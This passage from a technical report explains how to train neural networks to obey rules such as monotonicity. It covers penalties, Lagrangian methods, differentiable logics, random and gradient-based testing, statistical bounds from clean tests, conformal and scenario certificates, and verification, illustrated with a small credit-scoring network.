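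Ramirez and colleagues' main mathematical objection applies to a slightly different penalty, one that adds the limited quantity itself to the loss instead of only the amount over the limit. In their example, the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. The right answer is x = arcsin ε. Minimising cos x + c·sin x gives x = π/2 for any c below 1, which breaks the limit, and x = 0 for any c above 1, which satisfies the limit but makes cos x larger than necessary. No weight c therefore gives the right answer. They exempt classical penalties on violations, such as the one on negative slopes, from this criticism.

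A Lagrangian method adjusts the weight during training. If g is the quantity that must stay at or below ε, the loss is

L = L_data + λ·(g − ε),

and at each step the program also updates the weight, called a multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(g − ε)).

The multiplier grows while g is over the limit and shrinks while g is under it. The step size η sets how fast the multiplier changes. Ramirez and colleagues tested this on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 percent. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. With the same 20 values as step sizes, the Lagrangian method hit the target 15 times. It reached 84 percent accuracy, against 74 percent for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. In their timing tests, the method made runs about 2 to 5 percent longer.

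That requirement was an average over the data, which a training run can measure fairly well. A rule for every input is much harder to meet. Wiedemann and colleagues fitted networks to 100 noisy observations of a curve with a slightly downward-sloping terrace in the middle. Their rule was that the fitted curve should never fall, so it conflicted with the data. They enforced the rule at 200 grid points, checked the slope at 10,000, and repeated each method 100 times. With no constraint, the slope was negative at 24 percent of the checked points. A penalty cut this to 0.6 percent, but only 2 of the 100 networks had no measured violation. The plain Lagrangian method also produced 2 networks with no measured violation, while the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a squared penalty to the multiplier term, produced 73.

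The violations that remained under the penalty were small, and the worst slope averaged about −0.0003. Multipliers do not prevent drift, because a multiplier falls to zero where the constraint is satisfied by a margin.

In their own method, Wiedemann and colleagues train a second network t(u), whose output can never be negative, and add the average of (s(u) − t(u))² to the loss. This pulls the slope towards a permitted value even where it is already positive. All 100 networks passed the check at 10,000 grid points, but Wiedemann and colleagues write that they have not formally certified the rule between those points.

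### Losses built from logical formulas

Not every rule is about a slope. A differentiable logic, as Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, define it, consists of a language for writing rules and a method for translating them into losses. One of the best known is DL2, short for "Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics". In DL2 a value of 0 means true, and larger values mean further from true. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) lists its basic translations:

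- "x ≤ y" becomes max(x − y, 0).
- "A and B" becomes the loss for A plus the loss for B.
- "A or B" becomes the loss for A times the loss for B.

The renters from the previous section score 620 at age 30, 610 at 50 and 615 at 65. The age rule requires the 65-year-old to score at least as high as both younger applicants, so the renters' DL2 loss is max(620 − 615, 0) + max(610 − 615, 0) = 5 + 0 = 5. The loss is zero for the homeowners, who score 640, 670 and 675. To train on the rule, the developer averages this loss over sampled applications, multiplies the average by a weight and adds the result to the data loss.

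The size of a DL2 loss can depend on how the developer writes the rule. Monotonicity can be written as "if a's income is no higher than b's, then a's score is no higher than b's", for applicants with equal credit histories. DL2 treats "if P then R" as "not P, or R" and multiplies the losses of the two parts. In the credit network, two applicants with the longest credit history and incomes of 0.95 and 1 score 0.95 and 0.94 respectively. The income gap is 0.05 and the score gap is 0.01, so the loss is their product, 0.0005. If the developer instead draws only pairs that meet the condition and translates just the conclusion, the loss for this pair is 0.01, 20 times as large.

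Semantic loss, from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, avoids this dependence on wording. It applies to networks whose outputs are probabilities p₁, …, pₙ for n yes-or-no variables. Up to a constant factor, the loss for a formula α is

−log Σ Π (pᵢ if variable i is true, 1 − pᵢ if it is false),

where the sum runs over every combination of values that satisfies α. The sum is the probability of satisfying the formula if each variable is drawn independently. Suppose exactly one of three labels must be true and the network outputs 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The three permitted combinations have probabilities 0.504, 0.054 and 0.024, which add up to 0.582, so the loss is −ln 0.582, or about 0.54. If the network is certain of one label and rules out the others, the loss is zero. The total loss is the existing loss plus w times the semantic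 loss.

This calculation covers every possible combination of output values, but only for one input at a time. The same is true of differentiable logics. In one such logic, *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024) translates the rule that two outputs differ by at most δ into δ minus their difference, and evaluates this at a particular reference input and a particular altered one. The phrase "for every input" has no exact translation here, so training uses a selection of inputs instead.

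### Training on counterexamples

Instead of drawing points at random, a developer can search for inputs that break the rule and train on those. If the search has found K pairs of applicants (aₖ, bₖ), where bₖ has the higher income but should not have the lower score, the loss becomes

L = L_data + ρ · (1/K) Σ max(0, f(aₖ) − f(bₖ))².

The developer can also add the inputs, with corrected answers, to the ordinary training data. Both methods concentrate training on known failures, which is very useful when a random batch rarely contains one.

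Retraining a model on the failures a search finds doesn't guarantee that it will satisfy the constraint elsewhere. Suppose the search finds the applicants at (0.98, 1) and (1, 1), who score 0.98 and 0.94, and that retraining moves the threshold in the second ReLU from 1.98 to 1.995. The two applicants now score 0.98 and 0.985, so the counterexample is gone. But an applicant at (0.995, 1) scores 0.995, which is more than the 0.985 of the richer applicant at (1, 1). The model is better, because the triangle where it violates the constraint has shrunk to a sixteenth of its former area, but the remaining violations are harder to find, since a random point lands in the triangle only about once in 80,000 draws.

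The developer can repeat the search and retraining until the search finds no more counterexamples. If a sound verifier does the searching and proves that none remain, its last run provides a certificate, which the training alone does not. COMET, by Sivaraman and colleagues, retrains the model on counterexamples and also corrects each output when the model is in use.

### Why the training run cannot certify its own result

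The credit network gives the same score as the simpler function ReLU(x1), which satisfies the rule everywhere, for every applicant outside the triangle. If no training example or penalty point falls inside the triangle, the two functions have the same prediction errors, the same penalty and the same slopes at every sampled point. A developer therefore can't use any number computed from those points to determine which of the two functions the training has produced.

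Drawing new points at every step helps, but none of those points check the final network. A run of 10,000 steps with 256 points each would check more than 2.5 million points, and about 500 of them would land in a triangle of the original size. But each step checks the network before updating it, so even the last batch checks a version that the final update then changes.

A penalty of exactly zero over the whole domain would be a proof. Over the whole square, the penalty is the integral

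∫ max(0, −s(u))² du.

The integrand is never negative, so the integral can be zero only if points with a negative slope take up no area. Each linear piece of a ReLU network takes up some area, so if the integral is zero, no piece slopes downwards. Since the output has no jumps, the score then never falls as income rises. The credit network's integral is 0.0008, so the network breaks this rule.

Sampling cannot establish that the integral is zero, because it replaces the integral with an average over finitely many points, and that average is zero whenever all the points miss the violations. Even 10,000 random points have about a 14 percent chance of missing the triangle, and for any number of points there is a triangle small enough to fit between them. A grid of points could support a proof if the developer also had a proven limit on how much the slope can change between neighbouring points.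 Ordinary training does not supply such a limit, and in a ReLU network the slope can jump. To get the exact integral, the developer would have to account for every linear piece, which is a task for a verifier.

The exception is a domain small enough to check completely. If everything on an application except age were fixed, the age rule would cover only 1,716 pairs of ages. A penalty of zero on every pair would prove that the model follows the rule for that application.

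Checking more points also helps less when a network can bend sharply between them. Wiedemann and colleagues repeated their monotonicity test with a network built from sine functions, which can oscillate between grid points. In the run they plot, the penalty on the 200-point grid became small while violations persisted between the points. Over ten runs with a penalty, an average of 1.6 percent of the 10,000 checked points had a negative slope. The worst slope averaged −0.38, which is too large to be rounding error.

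The problem grows with the number of inputs, because a fixed number of points covers a larger space more thinly. In another test, the networks had to be convex, meaning they never curve downwards. Training used 10,000 new points at each step, and the final check used 10 million. With two inputs, all five networks trained with Wiedemann and colleagues' method passed. With three, two of the five failed, although on average only 3 points in 10 million showed a violation. A check of 100,000 points would probably have found no violation in either. With four or five inputs, every network failed.

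### How many violations are left

The number of violations left after training varies widely between experiments. In *ENFORCE*, Lastruccio and Schweidtmann (2025) trained a small network to predict a curve that had to stay between an upper and a lower bound. The 1,200 training examples contained random noise and a bias that pushed the values towards the bounds. An ordinary network went over the upper bound at 15.33 percent of 300 test points and under the lower bound at 9.33 percent. A squared penalty with a weight of 1 reduced these figures to 4 percent and zero.

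A projection layer, which moves each prediction to a permitted value, left no violations among the same 300 points, while the penalty left 12. This comparison is slightly unfair to penalties, since a larger weight might have removed those 12 violations, though perhaps with reduced accuracy.

A model can have a high satisfaction rate and still violate the constraint very close to the data. In *DeepSaDe*, Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023) trained networks with several kinds of penalty and measured the share of records on which each rule held. They then used the verifier Marabou to search for a counterexample near every record, allowing each input to change by up to a tenth of its range.

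| Rule | Training method | Records that satisfy the rule | Records with a counterexample nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| A household's expenses stay below its income, and its spending on going out below 5 percent of income | Custom penalty | 93.5% | 97% |
| Refuse a loan to anyone with a low salary and no credit history | Semantic loss or fuzzy-logic penalty | 100% | 0.2% |
| Classify every Beatles song as rock or pop | Semantic loss | 99.97% | 42% |
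| The same | Fuzzy-logic penalty | 99.97% | 29% |

The music classifiers broke the rule on about 3 records in 10,000, yet the verifier found violations among slightly altered versions of roughly a third of the records. Some of these altered songs may not resemble any real recording, so the verifier's figure doesn't predict how often the classifiers would fail in use. Goyal and colleagues deliberately included training records that broke the rules, which made the task harder but is realistic for data such as past lending decisions.

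Training can also fail when the inputs change. Wang, Fang and Zhang (2026), in *DiffSlack*, note that how well a penalty works depends on its weight and on how well the training data cover the inputs. Sudoku is an unusually clean test of the effect of coverage, because its rules are the same for every puzzle. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, report results for SATNet, a 2019 network that learns from solved puzzles using a smoothed version of a logic solver. It solved 98.3 percent of test puzzles with 31 to 42 digits filled in, like those in its training data, but only 3.2 percent of puzzles with 17 to 34 digits filled in.

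A newer network, AKOrN, did much better on the sparser puzzles. It still failed on about 10.5 percent of them, even though it generated 4,096 candidate answers per puzzle and chose among them by vote. A proper Sudoku has only one solution, so a wrong grid must break a rule or change one of the given digits.

These networks learned the rules from examples rather than from a penalty for breaking a stated rule, so the results are weak evidence about how well penalties work. They do show that a network can appear to have learned a rule when it has learned something that works only on familiar inputs. Kong and colleagues also stress that one cannot tell from average accuracy whether a particular answer is right. In Sudoku, a separate program can check a finished grid in less than a microsecond.

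### The case for penalties

Penalties remain popular because they need no special network structure, work with almost any rule that a developer can express as a differentiable loss, and add no computation when the model is used. In Lastruccio and Schweidtmann's test with two bounds, the network trained with a penalty took 0.0003 seconds to process the test points, while the one with a projection layer took 0.02 seconds. A penalty may be enough when a rule is only a preference or when rare violations do little harm.

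A penalty can even improve accuracy, because a correct rule gives the network information that noisy or scarce data may not. In the same test, the penalty lowered the prediction error from 7.84 to 6.86 percent. Xu and colleagues got a much larger gain on the MNIST handwritten digits when only 100 of the training images had labels. Semantic loss let the network learn from the unlabelled images too, and accuracy rose from 78.46 to 98.38 percent. A simpler term that rewards confident predictions reached 96.27 percent, so most of the gain did not depend on logic.

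The improvement is not automatic. In another of Lastruccio and Schweidtmann's tests, where the outputs had to satisfy an equation, a penalty nearly tripled the average percentage error, from 0.34 to 0.94. It cut the largest violation by more than half but hardly changed the average violation.

A monotonicity penalty from Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025), in *DIM*, shows why better accuracy is not evidence that the rule holds. For each feature that should raise the output, the method:

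1. fits a straight line with slope a to the network's predictions in the current batch, as a function of that feature;
2. sorts the records by prediction, from lowest to highest;
3. compares each rise in the prediction, Δf, with the change along the line, Δg = a·Δx, where Δx is the change in the feature;
4. adds up the squares of max(0, Δg − Δf) and divides by the number of records.

The total loss is the mean squared prediction error plus λ times this penalty.

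Salim and colleagues tested it on 67,498 pairs of places in Chicago, predicting the number of ride-hailing trips between them. They combined four kinds of network with five features, such as job density at the destination. In 19 of the 20 combinations, the best penalty weight gave a lower squared error than no penalty, in one case by 36 percent. But the average absolute error rose in 8 of the 20. Choosing the best of five weights each time also makes the method look better than it is. For one network and feature, a weight of 0.2 lowered the squared error from 14.4 to 12.3, but a weight of 0.4 raised it to 21.0.

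The results tables list prediction errors, not violations, and this penalty would be a poor measure of violations anyway. Suppose three records have feature values of 1, 2 and 3, and the network predicts 3, 2 and 1. The predictions fall as the feature rises, when they should rise with it. But the fitted line falls too, so every Δg equals the matching Δf and the penalty is zero. The method also compares records whose other features may differ, while monotonicity concerns changes in one feature with all other inputs held fixed. DIM may well reduce overfitting, but even a penalty of zero on every record would not show that the network is monotonic.

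A penalty that measures the right property can make a later proof easier. No verifier can prove a rule that the network breaks, so removing violations is a necessary first step. The developer can also train for slightly more than the rule requires, for example by penalising any slope below 0.05 instead of below zero. If a verifier's lower bound on the slope can be up to 0.04 too low, the verifier can certify a network whose smallest slope is 0.05 but may fail to certify one whose smallest slope is 0.01, although both obey the rule.

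## Testing for violations, and what a clean test supports

After training a model to follow a rule, a developer usually tests it by looking for inputs that make it break the rule. If the search finds none, either none exist or the search missed them. The chance of a miss depends on how the developer chose the inputs to test.

### Random tests

The simplest test draws inputs at random and checks the rule at each one. On the credit network, 1,000 random points all miss the bad corner with probability 0.9998^1000, or about 82 percent. A tester needs about 15,000 points for a 95 percent chance of hitting it.

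These figures assume that the tester can read the model's slopes. Someone who can only submit applications and see the scores has to compare pairs of applicants. Only about eight random pairs in a million show the violation, so a test of 1,000 random pairs misses it more than 99 percent of the time.

The corner can shrink very quickly as the model takes in more features. Suppose the second unit adds up d features, each scaled from 0 to 1, and switches on when the sum comes within 0.02 of its maximum:

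f = ReLU(x1) − 3·ReLU(x1 + … + xd − (d − 0.02)).

If all the other features equal 1, raising income from 0.98 to 1 still lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.94, so the violation is as large as before. But the share of the domain where the slope is negative is now 0.02^d / d!.

| Features | Share of the domain with a negative slope | Random points for a 95 percent chance of hitting it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
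| 3 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.2 million |
| 4 | 1 in 150 million | 450 million |
| 5 | 1 in 37.5 billion | 112 billion |

The share shrinks when the flaw appears only where several features take unusual values together. If the second unit ignored the extra features, the share would stay at 1 in 5,000.

In *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, Sharma and Wehrheim (2020) compared three ways of choosing pairs of inputs to test. They trained nine kinds of model on ten datasets and allowed each method roughly 1,000 pairs per model. Property-based testing, which here generated random pairs that met the rule's condition, found violations in 42 of the 90 models. Adaptive random testing, which prefers pairs far from those already tried, found them in 58. Their own method trains a decision tree to imitate the model, uses a solver to compute a counterexample for the tree, and tries that counterexample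 on the model. It found violations in 68 models.

At least 77 of the 90 models were not monotonic, including nine that the two random methods caught and the tree-based method missed. The exact number is unknown. Adaptive random testing therefore found no violations in at least 19 models that broke the rule, and property-based testing found none in at least 35. Violations were hardest to find in models from LightGBM, a training program with a setting that should guarantee monotonicity. Neither random method found a violation in any of its ten models, while the tree-based method found violations in two.

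### Plots of one feature at a time

Many developers check monotonicity by plotting the score against one feature while holding the others fixed. On the credit network, a plot against income shows the dip only for the 2 percent of applicants with x2 above 0.98. One detailed plot is still a hundred times as likely to reveal the flaw as one random point. A coarse plot is much less likely to reveal it. With 20 evenly spaced incomes, the last two are about 0.947 and 1, and the score is lower at 1 than at 0.947 for only a quarter of a percent of applicants.

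With more than one monotonic feature, perfect plots can also mislead, as all four did for the COMPAS network of Liu and colleagues. A small function shows how this can happen. Suppose the score should rise with both u and v, and the model computes

g(u, v) = u + v − 3·ReLU(u + v − 1.5).

For an applicant at (0.4, 0.4), raising either feature alone to 1 brings the sum to only 1.4, so the ReLU stays at zero and both plots are straight rising lines. Raising both features to 1 makes the ReLU positive, and the score falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

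More plots would help, but they cover very little of the domain. A grid with ten values for each of the 13 COMPAS features has 10 trillion points, and four plots at that resolution show at most 40 of them.

### Gradient-based search

A tester with access to the weights can search for violations more directly. For a given applicant, Liu and colleagues pose this as an optimisation problem. Among all applicants whose monotonic features are no higher and whose other features are the same, find the one with the highest score. If that score beats the given applicant's, the two form a counterexample. Solving the problem exactly is a job for a verifier, but a gradient search can look for a good answer cheaply:

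1. Start from some pair of inputs that meets the rule's condition.
2. Compute how the size of the violation changes with each feature.
3. Move every feature a little in the direction that increases the violation, without leaving the domain.
4. Repeat until the violation stops growing, then start again from another pair.

In the credit network test, applicants a and b have the same credit history, b has the higher income, and the search maximises f(a) − f(b). If b starts outside the triangle, this difference equals a's income minus b's, so the search raises a's income and lowers b's until they are equal, then stops with a difference of zero. Credit history doesn't affect the difference there, so the gradient contains no information about the triangle. If b starts inside the triangle, the search usually reaches the worst violation in the domain, with a at (0.98, 1) and b at (1, 1).

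Gradient search finds the flaw only if the starting pair puts b in the triangle, and about 400 random pairs in a million do. A thousand searches from random starts therefore find the flaw about a third of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for testing a thousand random pairs without searching.

Testers can improve their chances of finding a violation by choosing the starting points well. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a tool that runs 128 searches in parallel, some from the extremes of the search space and others from random points between them. On the credit network, a search that started with b at the upper extreme of both features would find the violation at once, but it might miss a violation in the middle of the domain.

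Gradients can also be useless for numerical reasons. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), some classifiers trained on voting data were so confident that rounding made their computed gradients exactly zero, which stopped the search and made the models look more robust than they were. Earlier, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine uncertified defences against adversarial inputs, all presented as secure even against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on misleading gradients, and attacks designed around this effect could get past such defences.

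### The bound from n clean tests

Random tests have one advantage over cleverer searches, which is that a clean result supports a precise statistical claim. Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from a fixed distribution, and the model breaks the rule on a share p of that distribution. All n tests pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

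If n tests find no violations, the tester can state with 95 percent confidence that the true violation rate is at most about 3/n, because a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of producing a clean result. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who report operations without complications. For smaller samples the exact formula is better. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false alarms among 20 components and gives the exact limit of 13.9 percent, where 3/n would give 15 percent.

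A thousand clean tests are consistent with a violation rate as high as 0.3 percent, which is 15 times the share of the credit network's domain where the slope is negative. Ten thousand clean tests are consistent with up to about 300 violations in a million decisions. The tester needs about three billion clean tests to support a rate of at most one in a billion.

Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra tests than lowering the bound on the violation rate. After n tests with no violations, the bound at confidence 1 − δ is −ln(δ)/n, so going from 95 to 99.9 percent confidence takes only 2.3 times as many tests, while lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many.

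The same reasoning works if a few tests fail. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates control policies, calculates that 45 clean runs are enough to show a failure rate below 5 percent at 90 percent confidence. The tester needs 77 runs if one fails and 105 if two fail. Allowing some failures is reasonable when the requirement is a rate, but if a lender's rule must hold for everyone, one failure shows that the model breaks it.

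The bound also assumes one test of one finished model. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on separate samples, and each version has a violation rate at the limit. Each has a 5 percent chance of a clean result, so the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. If the developer reports only that version, the reported 95 percent confidence is wrong. Retraining on the failures and then reusing the same test inputs has a similar effect.

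Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far clean test results should shift the odds between a high rate of harm and a rate half as high. When the rates are 1 and 0.5 percent, 458 clean tests cut the odds of the higher rate tenfold. When the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, 520 clean tests cut those odds by only 23 percent. Kaur also audited eight test suites for AI models and found that current suites are adequate for frequent harms but too small by several orders of magnitude for rare, catastrophic ones.

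Kaur's calculation also shows how a gradient search that finds no violation could be stronger evidence than many clean random tests. Suppose a search finds a violation in 90 percent of bad models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. A single failed search is then as informative as about 4,400 clean random tests for distinguishing a violation rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.05 percent. But the tester has to know the search's success rates, and measuring them requires models with known violations, such as those in which researchers plant hidden counterexamples to test verifiers.

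### Very low failure rates

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, made the classic argument about the limits of testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission is at most one in a billion, which gives an average time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise calls the levels of reliability that one can scientifically justify "relatively modest".

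Butler and Finelli also examined ways around the problem, such as fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. They fitted such a trend to data on six programs. For one program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

Another approach is to run three separately written versions and take a vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But in the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and saw far more joint failures than independence predicts. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would again take an infeasible amount of testing.

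*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies extrapolation to language models. It estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, even if the query has not yet done so, and projects how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Its forecasts of misuse risk for 90,000 queries, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. The method is useful for planning, but it relies on near misses in the sample to show what the rarest cases look like. The credit network has no near misses. Its slope is 1 everywhere outside the triangle, so the sampled slopes show no trend toward −2.

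Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than they run in normal use. A credit model may well be one. A computer that checks a million applicants per second can check three billion in 50 minutes, and it can test monotonicity without knowing whether anyone repaid. But three billion applicants are hard to find. If the lender generates them artificially, the bound applies to the generator's distribution, which may rarely produce the kinds of applicants who are common in practice.

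### Turning samples into statistical certificates

Several methods extend the reasoning behind 3/n to other claims. They differ in what they guarantee and in what their stated probability refers to.

**Conformal prediction** puts a range around each prediction. Suppose a lender predicts the loss on each loan. It sets aside 99 past loans that played no part in training, measures the error of each prediction, and takes the 90th smallest error as the margin on either side of every new prediction. If the new loan is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 loans is equally likely, the true loss falls within the range at least 90 percent of the time. In general, for a range C(X) and a true outcome Y,

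P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

This probability is taken over the random draw of both the old loans and the new one, so there is no separate confidence level. It is an average over all borrowers, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that such coverage is not guaranteed within subgroups. If one applicant in seven is elderly, a lender can reach 90 percent coverage overall with 95 percent for everyone else and only 60 percent for the elderly.

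Covering the true outcomes also doesn't show that a model is monotonic, because predictions can fall as income rises while the ranges stay accurate. To apply the method to a constraint, the tester can use the size of the violation as the error. The chance that a new input violates the constraint by more than any of the n sampled inputs is then at most 1/(n + 1).

**Learn then Test** chooses a setting for a trained model, such as the cut-off for approving a loan. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, guarantee that the chosen setting λ satisfies

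P(R(λ) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where R is the error rate on new data and the probability covers the draw of the test data. The data must be independent draws from the distribution that the model will meet in use. For each candidate setting, the method calculates how likely such good results would be if the true error rate were above α, and it accepts the setting only if that probability is small enough. If no setting passes, it returns none.

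Making the threshold stricter as the number of candidates grows solves the problem of the developer with 20 versions. With the simplest correction, each version must pass at 0.05/20, or 0.25 percent. To support a violation rate of at most 0.03 percent, the developer then needs about 20,000 clean tests per version instead of 10,000, and can use the same inputs for every version.

**Seldonian algorithms** include a test of this kind in training. They select a candidate model and return it only if there is enough evidence that it meets the constraint. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) states the guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned model satisfies a constraint such as "the probability of causing harm should be at most 5%". It also notes that such an algorithm cannot regulate a model that someone else has already trained.

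A version for language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) returns "no solution found" if the candidate fails. Its guarantee uses Student's t-test, which assumes that the average measured harm follows a normal distribution. This assumption would be a serious mistake for a rare yes-or-no violation, because the average and spread of the sample are both zero after a clean test. The t-test's upper limit would then also be zero, and the credit network would appear to have no violations. The exact bound behind 3/n avoids this error, and the theorem allows other valid bounds in place of the t-test.

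**Scenario bounds** apply when the developer fits a model to the same samples that support the guarantee. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, use one for a network that is meant to show that a controlled system will probably reach its goal safely. They adjust the network's last layer, with d parameters, until N random states all satisfy the required conditions. If

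N ≥ 2(ln(1/δ) + d)/ε,

then with confidence 1 − δ, the conditions fail on a share of at most ε of the sampling distribution. The term d is the price of fitting to the test points. The theorem also requires the adjustment to be a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve exactly, which is why they adjust only the last layer.

With a million samples and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹, the limit was 0.0056 percent on a five-dimensional system, and the calculation took 31 seconds. The method for proving the conditions everywhere took nearly 32 hours on the same system. At ten dimensions, only the scenario method was practical. *SMC-ES* (2026) offers a similar guarantee for control policies: with confidence 1 − δ, a random scenario causes a failure with probability at most ε. Its title describes the policies as "formally verified", which a reader could easily take to mean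 that they cannot fail.

**Randomized smoothing** gives a local certificate for a classifier. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy, and outputs the most common answer. If the classifier gives that answer with probability at least p, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then no change to the input shorter than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the output. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and length is the ordinary straight-line distance. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64.

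The certificate covers every change within the radius, and its only uncertainty comes from estimating p with a finite number of noisy copies. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that existing methods typically keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1 percent, but says even this is too high where a guarantee must be absolute. Estimating p also takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 images with up to 100,000 noisy copies each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours.

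Still, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) judges that smoothing scales to larger models and datasets than exact certificates do. The developer has to deploy the smoothed classifier, because the certificate doesn't apply to the original one. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) therefore rules out its version of smoothing for physics simulations that must match the original model's output.

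### When the inputs shift or someone chooses them

Apart from smoothing, all of these guarantees rely on new inputs resembling the sampled ones.

| Method | What the stated probability covers | If the inputs shift | If someone chooses the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean random tests, Learn then Test, Seldonian algorithms | The draw of the test data | The bound applies only to the old distribution | A rare violation can become the usual case |
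| Conformal prediction | The draw of the old data and the new case | Coverage can fall far below the target | Coverage can fall unless the old data include similar attacks |
| Scenario bounds | The draw of the sampled states | Inputs may reach the violating region more often | An attacker can aim for the violating region |
| Randomized smoothing | The noise added to each input | Certificates stay valid, but fewer inputs may get one | Changes within the radius are covered, larger ones are not |

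Coverage can fall far below its target when the data shift. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied prediction tasks before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, with a coverage target of 90 percent. Coverage ranged from 83.6 to 99.9 percent on validation data similar to the training data, and from 12 to 100 percent on the later data. Standard statistical tests detected a shift in every task, so they could not be used to tell which guarantees had collapsed. A method that adapts to new outcomes restored the average coverage, but its prediction ranges became much less informative.

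Other repairs require some knowledge of the shift. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, derive a lower limit on coverage when the change in the inputs is bounded. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) describes methods that reweight the old data and work if the weights reflect how the distribution has changed. A lender entering a new market may know neither the size of the shift nor the right weights until many loans have matured.

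Developers also have to anticipate deliberate attacks. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, apply attacks to the old data before they set the margin. If these attacks have a suitable strength, coverage stays close to the target over a range of later attacks. This could work well against small distortions of an image, whose size a developer can plausibly limit in advance, but a broker who adjusts declared incomes is harder to plan for.

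### When a bounded rate is enough

A bounded violation rate is the right target when the requirement is itself a rate, as with the probabilistic thresholds in the EU AI Act. It also makes sense when nobody is choosing inputs to cause a failure, and when the developer can repair the harm of each violation. Suppose a lender uses a model only to decide which applications its staff read first. After 10,000 tests with no violations, the lender can be 95 percent confident that the model misplaces at most about 300 applications in a million. If each misplaced application costs $20 in extra work, the total is at most about $6,000 per million applications, which could easily be less than the cost of a proof.

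The same test result would be alarming in a flight control system. Butler and Finelli say such a system typically processes ten inputs per second. At 300 violations per million inputs, it could break its rule about once every five and a half minutes.

A low violation rate also isn't enough when the law protects each applicant, when people can search for the exceptions and exploit them, or when another argument depends on the constraint holding everywhere. Kong, Escobar and colleagues faced the last problem with their ten-dimensional system. Their network supports the claim that the system will reach the goal safely with a probability above 99.99 percent, but only if the required conditions also hold in the small region that sampling could not rule out.

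## Proving that a trained network has no violation

When sampling finds no violation, a verifier can determine whether one exists, but it needs the network's weights. A lender that can only send applications to a vendor's model therefore cannot use a verifier.

### Negating the rule

To prove a rule, a verifier writes down its opposite and shows that the opposite is impossible. For the lender's rule, the opposite is that two applicants a and b exist with

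0 ≤ a1 ≤ b1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ a2 = b2 ≤ 1 and f(a) > f(b).

Any solution to these conditions is a counterexample. If they have no solution, the rule holds for every applicant in the domain. Ladner and colleagues explain that each query in VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, also defines a counterexample, so a tool proves the property by showing that the query is unsatisfiable.

A monotonicity query is shorter when written in terms of the slope. In the credit network, the slope in x1 is 1 − 3z, where z is 1 if the second ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. The verifier checks whether the slope is negative for any applicant. The second ReLU is on for the applicant at (1, 1), so the minimum slope is −2 and the proof fails. If training had produced a weight of 0.9 instead of 3, the slope would be 1 − 0.9z, which is at least 0.1 for either value of z, and the proof would succeed.

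### Encoding a ReLU

The version with a weight of 0.9 is easy because the verifier can ignore which applicants switch the unit on. With more units, it usually can't. Take the network

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) − 0.9·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.98) − 0.9·ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.98).

The network's slope in x1 is 1 − 0.9z2 − 0.9z3, which would be −0.8 if z2 and z3 were both 1. But z2 = 1 requires x2 to be at least 0.98, and z3 = 1 requires x2 to be at most 0.02, so no applicant can turn on both units. The lowest slope for any applicant is therefore 0.1. To prove this, a verifier has to connect the values of z to the inputs.

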